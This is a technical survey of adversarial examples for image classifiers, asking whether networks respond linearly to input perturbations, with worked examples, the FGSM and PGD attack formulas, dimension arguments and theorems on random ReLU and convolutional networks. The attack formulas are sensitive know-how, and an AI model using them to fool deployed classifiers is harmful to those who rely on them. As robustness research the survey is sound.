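# Linear and non-linear responses of neural networks to input perturbations, and what they imply for explaining and finding adversarial examples

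## Classifiers, perturbations and what a linear response means

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, with classes such as "cat" or "school bus". For more than a decade the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear operation between them. Training adjusts the weights to fit a large set of labelled pictures. These networks label ordinary photographs well, but anyone with access to the weights can usually make a network return a wrong label, often with high confidence, by changing a photograph so slightly that a person notices little or nothing. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation.

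Researchers have disagreed since 2014 about what kind of function is vulnerable to adversarial examples. As a picture is pushed further in one fixed direction, the network's scores at first change in proportion to the push, but later they do not. Some researchers argue that the wrong label already appears while the response is proportional, so that adversarial examples come from networks behaving too simply around each picture. Others attribute them to the irregularity of these functions. The answer also affects how to search for adversarial examples, because the network's derivatives at the original picture are enough to find a harmful direction while the response is proportional, but a search has to recompute them as it goes once the response is no longer proportional.

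### Scores, margins and the size of a change

The input x is a list of n numbers. For the small colour images in the CIFAR-100 dataset, n is 3,072, and for the larger photographs in ImageNet, as usually prepared, it is 150,528. The network gives each class a raw score, called its logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, and the classifier is wrong when the margin is negative.

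A classifier with three pixels and two classes, A and B, is enough to show these quantities. Let its logits be

z_A = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and z_B = −x₁ + x₂ + 1.

The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) gets logits of 1.2 and 0.9. If A is the correct class, the margin is 0.3 and the softmax gives A a probability of about 57%. The margin for any input x is m(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1. The points where m is zero form the decision boundary, which here is a plane.

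To see whether a response is linear, it is better to plot logits or margins than probabilities, because the softmax is itself non-linear. Suppose the margin between two classes falls at a constant rate from 10 to −10. The probability of the correct class stays above 98% until the margin reaches 4 and is below 2% by −4, so a plot of the probability drops steeply even though the margin falls in a straight line.

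The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, the rule for turning a list of pixel changes into one number. The two most common are the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The maximum norm does not limit how many pixels change, as Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*. The size allowed is written ε (epsilon). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the maximum norm by the precision of digital images. An image file with 8 bits per pixel discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so they argued that a sensible classifier should not respond to them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called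 that choice reasonable but arbitrary, because the maximum norm gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the whole picture, which no human viewer would do. Both norms are stand-ins for visibility, which neither measures directly.

The input gradient ∇m(x) lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel. For a deep network, one backward pass computes it. In the three-pixel classifier it is (3, −2, 1) everywhere. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the perturbation that lowers the margin most moves every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its gradient entry, which gives (−ε, +ε, −ε). This lowers the margin by 6ε and reaches the boundary at ε = 0.05. If the Euclidean length is limited instead, the worst perturbation points straight against the gradient. It reaches the boundary after a distance of 0.3/√14, about 0.080, with pixel changes of roughly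 −0.064, +0.043 and −0.021. So the choice of norm changes the direction of the worst perturbation as well as its size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule for a linear boundary. The distance to the boundary equals the margin divided by the size of the gradient, measured as the sum of absolute entries under the maximum norm and as the Euclidean length under the Euclidean norm.

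### The first-order prediction

A deep network's gradient is not the same everywhere, and a prediction from the gradient at x can go wrong further out. Let f be a logit or a margin, d a fixed direction whose size is one in the chosen norm, and t the distance moved. Then

f(x + t d) = f(x) + t ∇f(x)·d + r(t).

The middle term is the proportional part. The remainder r(t) is the linearisation error, the difference between the true output and the output predicted from the gradient at x. The response is linear up to distance t if r(t) stays small compared with the middle term.

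For any function with a gradient at x, r(t) shrinks faster than t as t goes to zero, so the response to a sufficiently small push is always linear. This property doesn't distinguish a neural network from any other function with a gradient at x. A claim that a network responds linearly is informative only if it specifies a distance and a direction. The distance of interest is the one at which the label changes. The direction matters because the middle term is close to zero along a direction almost perpendicular to the gradient, so even a tiny remainder can be large relative to it.

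*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) includes a small network that illustrates r(t). The network's inputs are a person's age and income in thousands of dollars, and its outputs are a loan-approval score and a premium. Each output passes through a ReLU, the most common non-linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If an applicant goes from age 20 and an income of 30 to age 30 and an income of 50, and s is the fraction of the way covered, the approval score is max(0, −1 + 3s) and the premium is max(0, 4 − 6s). The gradient of the approval score is zero at the start, so the first-order prediction is that the score stays at zero. This is exact until a third of the way, at age 23⅓, when the ReLU switches on, and the true score reaches 2 by the end. The first-order prediction for the premium is exact until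 two thirds of the way, when its ReLU switches off. At the end, the predicted premium is −2 and the true premium is 0.

Two search methods recur throughout the literature, and they differ in how far they extend a first-order prediction. Both work on the training loss J(x, y), a number that is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

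x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Every pixel moves by ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. Among all perturbations within ε in the maximum norm, this one raises the proportional part of the loss the most, and for the three-pixel classifier it is exactly the (−ε, +ε, −ε) found above. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient before each:

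xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)) ).

The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the limit. The search often starts from a random point within the limit. Despite the word "descent" in the name, the steps are chosen to increase the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient at x, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so each gradient needs to approximate the change in loss well only over the length of one step.

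### Four meanings of "linear"

The literature states its central claim in several ways. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that networks are "too linear". *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) restates the idea as a network being approximately affine (linear plus a constant) over large regions of input space. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) calls the functions that certain random networks compute "very close to linear". The word "linear" can refer to at least four different properties, and a network can have one without another.

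The strictest meaning of a linear response is that the original and perturbed inputs lie in the same linear region. A ReLU network consists of affine pieces, and a new piece begins wherever a unit switches on or off. Within one piece, r(t) is exactly zero. The loan applicant's path crosses three pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur first took the linear explanation to require that both inputs lie in one region, then acknowledged that this was stronger than necessary, because the gradient only has to stay reasonably constant between them. That seems right, and Goodfellow and colleagues described the logits as piecewise linear in ε, which allows for more than one piece.

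A steady gradient is the weaker condition. The network may pass through many pieces so long as the gradient changes little, compared with its own length, from one end to the other. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give a short lemma that ties this to the first-order prediction. Take a step along the gradient, long enough that the prediction is a change of η in the output. The true change then differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change of the gradient within that distance of x. If the gradient nowhere changes by more than a tenth of its length, the prediction is off by a tenth at worst. The proof adds up the slope along the path, since

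r(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (∇f(x + s d) − ∇f(x))·d ds.

The integral also shows why the reverse does not hold. Only the part of the gradient's change that points along d contributes to r(t). A plot of logits against ε therefore shows a third property, a steady slope along one direction. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10x₁x₂ and the input moves from the origin along x₁, the output equals x₁ the whole way. The response is exactly linear, even though the gradient changes from (1, 0) at the origin to (1, 5) at x₁ = 0.5. Gradient measurements on this path would show a large change that output measurements would not, and both would be correct.

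"Linear" can also mean that the decision boundary is flat, which concerns only the points where the margin is zero. Replacing the margin m of the three-pixel classifier with its cube leaves the boundary as the same plane, but the margin no longer falls at a constant rate on the way there. From the input used above, the first-order prediction then puts the boundary at ε = 0.0167, a third of the true distance of 0.05. A method that computes its step length from the margin and the gradient would stop far short. FGSM would be unaffected, because cubing doesn't change the signs in the gradient and the step length is fixed beforehand. Conversely, the margin x₁ − x₂² has a constant slope along x₁, but its boundary is a parabola.

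Within a single linear region, the gradient and slope are steady and the boundary is flat. A steady gradient over a whole neighbourhood nearly guarantees a steady slope and a flat boundary, except in directions close to perpendicular to the gradient. But a steady slope or a flat boundary does not establish that the gradient is steady throughout the neighbourhood or that the network has a single linear region there. When a classifier has more than two classes, the margin has a kink wherever a different class becomes the runner-up, even if every logit is exactly linear, so the difference between two fixed logits is a cleaner measure.

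### Three scales

How linear a network looks depends mainly on the size of the perturbation. Bubeck and colleagues distinguished three scales of perturbation for inputs of Euclidean length √n, whose typical entry is about 1. Macroscopic perturbations have a length comparable to √n, mesoscopic ones are much smaller than √n, and microscopic ones are much smaller than 1. The microscopic scale is needed only for ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps when a unit switches, whereas the gradient of a smooth network changes gradually. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) uses these scales as a working description of actual classifiers. In this description, no ReLU switches on the microscopic scale, the mesoscopic scale covers the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, and the decision boundaries are very complicated on the macroscopic scale.

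A ReLU network is exactly affine at the microscopic scale by construction. At the macroscopic scale it must be non-linear, because a network that was affine across distances as large as the images themselves would be equivalent to a linear classifier. The disagreement is about the range between these scales, where a perturbation may cross many linear regions. If each crossing changes the gradient slightly and the changes largely cancel, the first-order prediction stays accurate, but it fails if the changes accumulate in one direction.

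The formal definition does not determine on which side a real attack falls, because it describes what happens as n grows without limit, and an actual image has a fixed n. The usual maximum-norm bounds, which Melamed and colleagues also use, are ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and ε = 4/255 for ImageNet. If every pixel moves by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is ε√n. This is about 1.7 for CIFAR-100, where √n is about 55, and 6.1 for ImageNet, where √n is about 388. These lengths are 3% and 1.6% of √n. The fractions are small, but with ε fixed they do not shrink as images get larger, whereas the strict definition of mesoscopic requires them to. A theorem about the limit can make linearity at these distances plausible, but whether a trained network has it must be measured.

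### How the dispute began

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for deep networks, which they had found with a general-purpose optimisation routine. They offered no detailed theory, but suggested that the misclassified inputs might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies close to every test image, much as a rational number lies close to every real number.

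Tanay and Griffin illustrate such a classifier with one meant to separate positive from negative numbers. It labels a number "plus" if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational, and "minus" otherwise. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability one, so the classifier makes no mistakes on any random test. Yet every test number has misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The analogy shows that a classifier can have perfect test accuracy and still make errors near every test point. It doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule, and as Tanay and Griffin point out, Szegedy and colleagues could only suggest that the high non-linearity of deep networks makes such pockets possible.

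Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, rejected this explanation a year later. They argued that linear behaviour is enough if the input has enough dimensions, and that commonly used units respond almost linearly because designers chose them to be easy to train. They also argued that the pockets do not exist. When they moved an input along the FGSM direction by varying ε, the errors filled long unbroken stretches. In their view, the direction of the perturbation matters much more than the exact point it reaches. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since finely scattered pockets in two separately trained networks would have no evident reason to coincide.

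## What a purely linear classifier predicts

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a classifier whose response is linear at every distance, so non-linearity cannot cause its errors. If such a classifier has adversarial examples, then adversarial examples do not require scattered pockets of misclassified inputs. How far this applies to deep networks is a separate question, as is the role of dimension, on which the early papers disagreed.

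### The worst perturbation and the distance to the boundary

Take two classes, A and B, and a score

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The classifier answers A when the score is positive and B when it is negative. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, and the linearisation error is zero however long the step. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the i-th term can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|, and a single perturbation reaches all of these maxima at once, as in the three-pixel classifier:

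δ = ε sign(w), which raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. If m is the average magnitude of a weight, the shift is εmn. The linear explanation depends on the factor n, the number of pixels. Each pixel changes by at most ε however many there are, but their contributions to the score add up. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights even when everything else in the picture is far stronger.

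The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖⁎, extends this result to other norms. It is the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations of size one, which is the sum of absolute weights for the maximum norm and the Euclidean length of w for the Euclidean norm. If the limit applies to the sum of all absolute changes, the best choice is to spend everything on the pixel with the largest weight, and the dual norm is that weight's magnitude. A perturbation of size ε moves the score by at most ε‖w‖⁎, so the rule for the distance to a linear boundary extends to every norm:

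|s(x)| / ‖w‖⁎.

An image is at risk if its score is small compared with the dual norm of the weights. Multiplying w and b by the same constant doesn't change which images are at risk.

### Why random noise does so little

Suppose a linear classifier has n = 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR image, and all its weights have magnitude m. At ε = 8/255, the worst perturbation shifts the score by εmn, about 96m. If a coin toss decides the sign of each input's change instead, every input still changes by 8/255, but the contributions mostly cancel. The shift then has mean zero and standard deviation εm√n, about 1.7m. The worst shift is √n, or about 55, times this standard deviation. Random signs have a chance of less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁶ of producing even half of the worst shift.

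For an image with a score of 10m, the worst perturbation brings the score to zero at ε = 10/3,072, or about 0.8/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel. A perturbation with random signs, even at the full 8/255, would have to change the score by nearly six standard deviations to do the same, which happens a few times in a billion.

Real weights are unequal, so the ratio between the sizes of random noise and adversarial perturbation needed to change the classification depends on how the weights' magnitudes are distributed. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved that for noise limited in the maximum norm, this ratio is of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to constants that depend on how often the noise has to succeed. ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √n when all weights have equal magnitude and about 0.8√n when w points in a random direction, which gives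 44 for 3,072 inputs. It falls to 1 when the classifier uses a single pixel, because noise in different pixels can no longer cancel. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already shown that for the Euclidean norm, the ratio is of order √n whatever the weights.

Between random noise and the worst-case perturbation is the case where an attacker can combine only k randomly drawn directions and picks the worst combination. The perturbation must then be about √(n/k) times as long as the worst-case one, according to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). With k at 1% of n, it is only ten times as long and may still be invisible, so even a small choice of directions can make mostly random noise dangerous.

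The cancellation also explains why training on noisy pictures gives little protection, since almost none of the noise resembles an adversarial perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. Trained without noise on handwritten digits, it misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. The error was 86.2% after training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel and 90.4% after training with changes drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

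Tolerance of random noise is by itself weak evidence that networks are linear, because random noise would also almost never hit an error if errors lay in rare, densely scattered pockets. But the linear account also predicts how much larger random noise must be than an adversarial perturbation to cause an error. Franceschi and colleagues extended their bounds to classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the image, and found that the predictions matched the noise tolerance of deep image classifiers.

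### Threes and sevens

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They trained logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, to tell 3s from 7s. FGSM is exact for such a model, and it adds the same perturbation to every 3 and the negative of that perturbation to every 7. The classifier's error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% at ε = 0.25, so for nearly all the digits the score's magnitude was less than a quarter of ‖w‖₁.

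An ε of 0.25 is a large change, a quarter of the full range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that an MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. Tanay and Griffin doubted that these are the same kind of adversarial example as those that affect deep networks. The best-known example from the 2014 paper changes a photograph by ε = 0.007 to fool GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, and the change looks like noise. The perturbation for 3s and 7s is about 36 times larger and plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues thought people would not connect it with the difference between the digits, but Tanay and Griffin pointed out that it resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. If that is right, the attack works partly by adding a faint 7 to each 3, so it is much less surprising that it fools the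 classifier.

### Does the weakness grow with dimension?

Tanay and Griffin also objected to the central step of the derivation. The worst shift, εmn, grows with the number of pixels n, but if the typical weights and pixel values stay the same, so does the undisturbed score w·x. The distance to the boundary is the ratio of the two, so n cancels.

They tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and adding a little random noise to both versions. They then trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier designed to leave the widest gap between the classes, on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change per pixel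 of 0.16 in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones. The visibility of the attack therefore barely changed, although the dimension increased 51-fold. Tanay later concluded in *Adversarial Examples, Explained* that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples.

The objection is correct for enlarged pictures, but it depends on w·x growing in proportion to n. This happens when the weights match a pattern in the picture, because most pixels' contributions then have the same sign. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the contributions mostly cancel, and the undisturbed score grows only as √n. With pixel values of typical size 0.5, the score is then about 0.5m√n, and the distance to the boundary is about 0.5/√n. That is 2.3/255 for a CIFAR image and 0.33/255 for an ImageNet photograph. Dimension therefore matters for a classifier whose weights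 are mostly unrelated to its inputs.

For a linear classifier that does match its inputs, the difference between the class averages limits the average distance to the boundary. The average score of class A minus the average score of class B is w·(μ_A − μ_B), where μ_A and μ_B are the average images. This can't exceed ‖w‖⁎ times the size of μ_A − μ_B. With equally common classes and no errors, the average distance to the boundary is therefore at most half the distance between the two average images. Fawzi and colleagues based their analysis of linear classifiers on a bound of this type. It holds however the classifier was trained. They illustrated it with square images that contain one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. All pixels of the vertical class are also brighter by a small amount a, and all pixels of the horizontal class are darker by a. The line averages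 out, so the class averages differ by only 2a per pixel. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by summing the pixels, but changing each pixel by a is enough to fool it. No error-free linear classifier can withstand larger changes on average, regardless of image size. For images of 2 × 2 pixels, a quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, and fooling it takes a change that visibly alters the line. Fawzi and colleagues attributed the weakness to classifiers that are not flexible enough for their task.

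*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected the growth rate in another way. The factor n in εmn assumes that m stays fixed as inputs are added. But networks are usually initialised by drawing each weight with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps the outputs on the same scale. The typical weight then shrinks as 1/√n, so the worst shift grows as ε√n while the score does not grow. The paper proved that the same rate holds for deep ReLU networks at initialisation, whether fully connected or convolutional. The sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient grows as √n, almost regardless of architecture. The proof assumes that the weights are independent between layers and that each ReLU switches off half its inputs independently of the weights. It does not cover residual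 connections, and layers that average over neighbouring pixels reduce the gradients.

A theorem about untrained weights may not hold after training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks on each size, all with the same number of parameters. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the gradient sums still grew as √n, and networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable.

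Tanay and Griffin also enlarged images but found no effect. A short calculation for linear models suggests that both results could be right, despite the apparent contradiction. If every pixel is replaced with k copies, a classifier can split each original weight W into k equal parts of W/k. This leaves the score and ‖w‖₁ unchanged, and therefore also the distance to the boundary. A penalty on squared weights, such as the one in a support vector machine, favours this even split. Gradient descent from random weights without a penalty never removes the initial random differences between the weights of a pixel's copies. The copies always have the same value, so every training step changes their weights by the same amount. These differences have no effect on the score of any clean enlarged image, but an attacker who can change the copies separately can exploit them, and their contribution to ‖w‖₁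 grows as √n.

Convolutional networks share weights across the image, so the calculation does not transfer to them directly, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed something similar. During training, the gradients became smaller on the training images but larger on the test images, and this discrepancy grew as √n. They suggested that away from the training data, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialisation. Training on PGD examples weakened the dependence on image size, and enough of this training removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. The growth with dimension therefore seems to come from how networks are initialised and trained, rather than being an inevitable result of having many pixels.

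### Perturbations that leave the true label alone

The derivation has another gap. Moving against w changes the classifier's answer fastest, but if the classifier is good, it may also change the correct answer quickly. A perturbation that really turns a 3 into a 7 is not an adversarial example. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) works out what happens when the attacker isn't allowed to change the correct answer.

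Suppose the true label depends on a linear score w⋆·x, and the trained classifier uses weights ŵ that approximate w⋆ imperfectly. An attack δ is consistent if it changes the classifier's answer without changing the true score, which requires w⋆·δ = 0. With no bias term, an unrestricted attack of size ε exists when ε‖ŵ‖⁎ ≥ |ŵ·x|, which is the distance formula again. For a consistent attack, ‖ŵ‖⁎ is replaced by the distance, in the dual norm, from ŵ to the nearest multiple of w⋆. In the Euclidean case, this is the length of the part of ŵ perpendicular to w⋆. A consistent attack can therefore exploit only the classifier's error about the direction of w⋆, and none exists if ŵ points exactly along w⋆. The condition holds for any distribution of inputs. It also covers the artificial image classes that Tanay and Griffin built to show a linear classifier with no adversarial examples, where the learned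 weights matched the true feature.

In high dimension even a small error of direction is costly. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with independent entries and a typical length of 1, and let c be the correlation between ŵ and w⋆. Under the Euclidean norm, the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues gives the probability that a consistent attack exists as

2Φ(ε√n · √(1 − c²)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 3,072, a correlation of 0.99 and a perturbation one tenth as long as the input, the probability is about 57%. With ten inputs instead of 3,072 it is under 4%. For any fixed ε it approaches one as n grows, unless the correlation is perfect. More training data improves the correlation, but in their setting no amount of data proportional to n makes it perfect, even for the best possible estimator. Some consistent attacks therefore remain whatever the training method.

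This restores a role for dimension, but under an assumption that images violate. Pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so most of the variation lies in a few directions. When Vilucchio and colleagues concentrated the variance in a similar way, consistent attacks became less likely. Consistent attacks were still more likely for classifiers whose misplaced weight lay in directions where the inputs hardly vary, which agrees with Tanay and Griffin's tilted-boundary explanation. The theory also requires the true score to stay exactly the same, which is stricter than keeping the true label, so it gives a lower bound on the number of label-preserving attacks.

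### From linear classifiers to deep networks

These results show that even a linear classifier has adversarial examples if its weights deviate from the true rule, or if the average images of the classes differ little per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to conclude that deep networks fail for the same reason, but this doesn't follow from any calculation about linear models. A deep network could also make errors that a linear model cannot, and these could lie closer to the original image than the errors linearity explains.

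To first order, an attack of size ε raises a network's loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and plotting vulnerability against the average size of this gradient. The points fell almost on a single curve, regardless of training method. Penalising large gradients during training also had nearly the same effect as training on adversarial examples, as the first-order formula predicts.

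They concluded that the vulnerability is largely a first-order effect, but their tests used an ε of 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), a sixth of the usual 8/255 for images of this kind. The match between vulnerability and gradient size also does not establish that the response is linear up to the point where the label changes, because vulnerability would still follow gradient size if the gradient changed direction along the perturbation but kept roughly the same length.

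## What has been proved about random and trained networks

A series of theorems since 2020 guarantees that, for networks with random weights, the gradient changes little between an input and the point where the network's answer changes, which those experiments could not guarantee. These networks are untrained and have not learned to classify anything, so in this literature an adversarial example is just a nearby input at which the output has the opposite sign.

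### Why a short step is enough

Bubeck and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer of k units and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√k) · (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)).

Here ψ is the non-linear function, such as a ReLU. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the entries of each weight vector wᵢ are Gaussian with variance 1/n, so wᵢ has length about 1. The input has length √n.

The input to each unit, wᵢ·x, then typically has size about 1. Because the signs aᵢ are random, the k contributions mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √k, and the factor 1/√k in front cancels this growth. With ReLUs, the output is approximately Gaussian with a standard deviation of √½, about 0.71. The gradient is a sum of nearly perpendicular vectors of length about 1, scaled by the same factor. About half of these vectors drop out because their ReLUs are inactive, so the gradient's length is also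 about 0.71.

If the gradient stays steady over the whole step, the output reaches zero after a distance of |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, which is of order 1 regardless of the number of pixels. The input has length √n, so a step of length 1 is 1/√n of it, or about 1.8% for a CIFAR image (n = 3,072) and 0.26% for an ImageNet photograph (n = 150,528). For large ReLU networks, the distance is distributed like the magnitude of a standard Gaussian variable, so a step shorter than 1.96 is enough for 95% of inputs. A step of 1.96 is 3.5% of the input's length for CIFAR and 0.5% for ImageNet.

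A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, and its gradient points in a nearly random direction. The result therefore matches the earlier one for a linear classifier whose weights are unrelated to the picture.

All of this depends on the gradient staying nearly constant. For a smooth ψ, Bubeck and colleagues showed that the second derivative of f in any direction is at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore changes by at most about 1/√n over a step of length 1, and it could change by as much as its own length only over distances close to √n.

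A ReLU network has no useful second derivative, so the proof instead counts the units that switch on or off. A rough calculation shows why these switches change the gradient so little. A step of length 1 perpendicular to the input rotates it by an angle of about 1/√n, which switches a fraction 1/(π√n) of the units. For a CIFAR image this is 0.57%, or about 57 units in a layer of 10,000, so the step crosses dozens of linear regions. But each switch adds or removes a small vector with a random sign, and these changes mostly cancel, so the gradient changes by only about 11% of its length. For an ImageNet photograph, it changes by about 4%.

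This calculation assumes the direction is chosen without knowledge of the weights, but an attacker uses the weights to choose it. Bubeck and colleagues therefore had to show that the gradient changes little in every direction at once. They covered the neighbourhood of x with a fine grid, bounded the probability of a large change at each grid point, and added up these probabilities. For ReLUs, their proof requires somewhat more units than inputs (k of at least order n log² n), but fewer than about exp(n^0.24).

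They also noted that in the ReLU case, one direction works for all inputs: the sum of all the vectors aᵢwᵢ. Only its sign depends on whether the output is positive or negative. The output changes at a rate of about 0.5 along this direction and 0.71 along the gradient, so a universal perturbation needs to be only about √2 times as long as one along the gradient. This is a simple version, for random networks, of the universal perturbations that researchers have found for trained ones.

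### From shrinking layers to convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers random ReLU networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input, with probability approaching one as the input dimension n grows, gradient flow changes the sign of the output within a distance of order 1/√n times the input's length, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so it follows the gradient as its direction changes.

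The proof shows that the gradient's length stays above a fixed value throughout the neighbourhood, which is enough for gradient flow to lower a positive output steadily to zero even if the gradient changes direction. A shrinking layer makes this possible because its random weight matrix has many more columns than rows. Even if a large share of the incoming units switch off, the remaining columns can still move the layer's output in every direction. The theorem therefore explains why a search by many small steps succeeds, but it gives little support to the claim that the response is linear.

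Daniely and Schacham also trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with two to eight layers and 100 units in each hidden layer. They rescaled the digits to a length of 28, the square root of the number of pixels. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. This is the order of magnitude the theorem predicts, although the theorem doesn't cover trained weights or hidden layers of equal width.

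For two-layer networks, Bubeck and colleagues removed the restriction to narrow layers and replaced gradient flow with a single gradient step. Their proofs use near-linearity, and they presented the theorems as confirming the linear explanation. They also tested 100 random inputs on each of 100 random networks. Once n and k were both above 50, a step along the gradient changed the output's sign for every input. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed larger n and k.

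Bartlett and colleagues then proved the result for random ReLU networks of any constant depth. The narrowest layer only has to be wider than some power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. They split the change in the gradient into one term per layer, each measuring the effect of the units that switch on or off in that layer. Because everything the network computes from nearby inputs has to pass through the few dimensions of any narrow earlier layer, they started a new, smaller grid at each such bottleneck. The bound on the perturbation's size still shrinks as 1/√n, but its constant grows exponentially with the number of layers.

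These proofs left open whether extremely wide networks might be more robust. Montanari and Wu showed in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that they are not. Their theorems put no upper limit on the width, cover networks of any fixed depth, and allow almost any non-linear operation whose slope does not grow too fast. The abstract contrasts the method with proving that the network is approximately linear around x, but the proof still shows that the first-order prediction is accurate along the gradient direction. This is the steady slope described earlier. The proof does not show that the gradient is steady throughout the neighbourhood.

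The calculation is difficult because the gradient direction itself depends on the random weights. In a two-layer network, however, the slopes of the hidden units at x depend on the first-layer weights only through the numbers wᵢ·x. Given those numbers, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are still random, so Montanari and Wu could calculate the output after the step as if they had drawn those parts afresh. When the input moves by s times the gradient, the output changes by s times the average squared slope of the activation function ψ, plus an error that shrinks to zero as the network grows. For ReLUs, that average is one half.

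All these theorems are about fully connected networks, whereas most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step of constant length changes the sign of a random convolutional network's output with probability at least 0.95. If most pixels are not close to zero, the step's length is again a fraction of order 1/√n of the input's length. Daniely (2025) had already shown that such networks have adversarial examples, but at a larger distance from the input and without a way to find them.

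A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so its full weight matrix has far fewer independent random numbers than entries. To handle this, Daniely and Mehalel split the input into spatial frequencies. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so the full matrix breaks into many small random matrices that standard methods can handle. Their theorem requires constant depth and limits how much the number of channels can grow from layer to layer. It also excludes ReLUs, because the activation function ψ must have a continuous second derivative, but they conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLUs.

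### Could there be closer adversarial examples?

Even when an attack succeeds at a distance of order 1, there could still be a small region much closer to the input where the function has the opposite sign. Ruling this out requires a limit on how steep the function can be anywhere. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) derives such a limit for random ReLU networks. In wide networks without bias terms, the steepest slope in the whole input space exceeds the typical gradient length by a factor of order √ln(eL), where L is the number of hidden layers. This expression is only 1.8 for ten hidden layers and 2.4 for a hundred.

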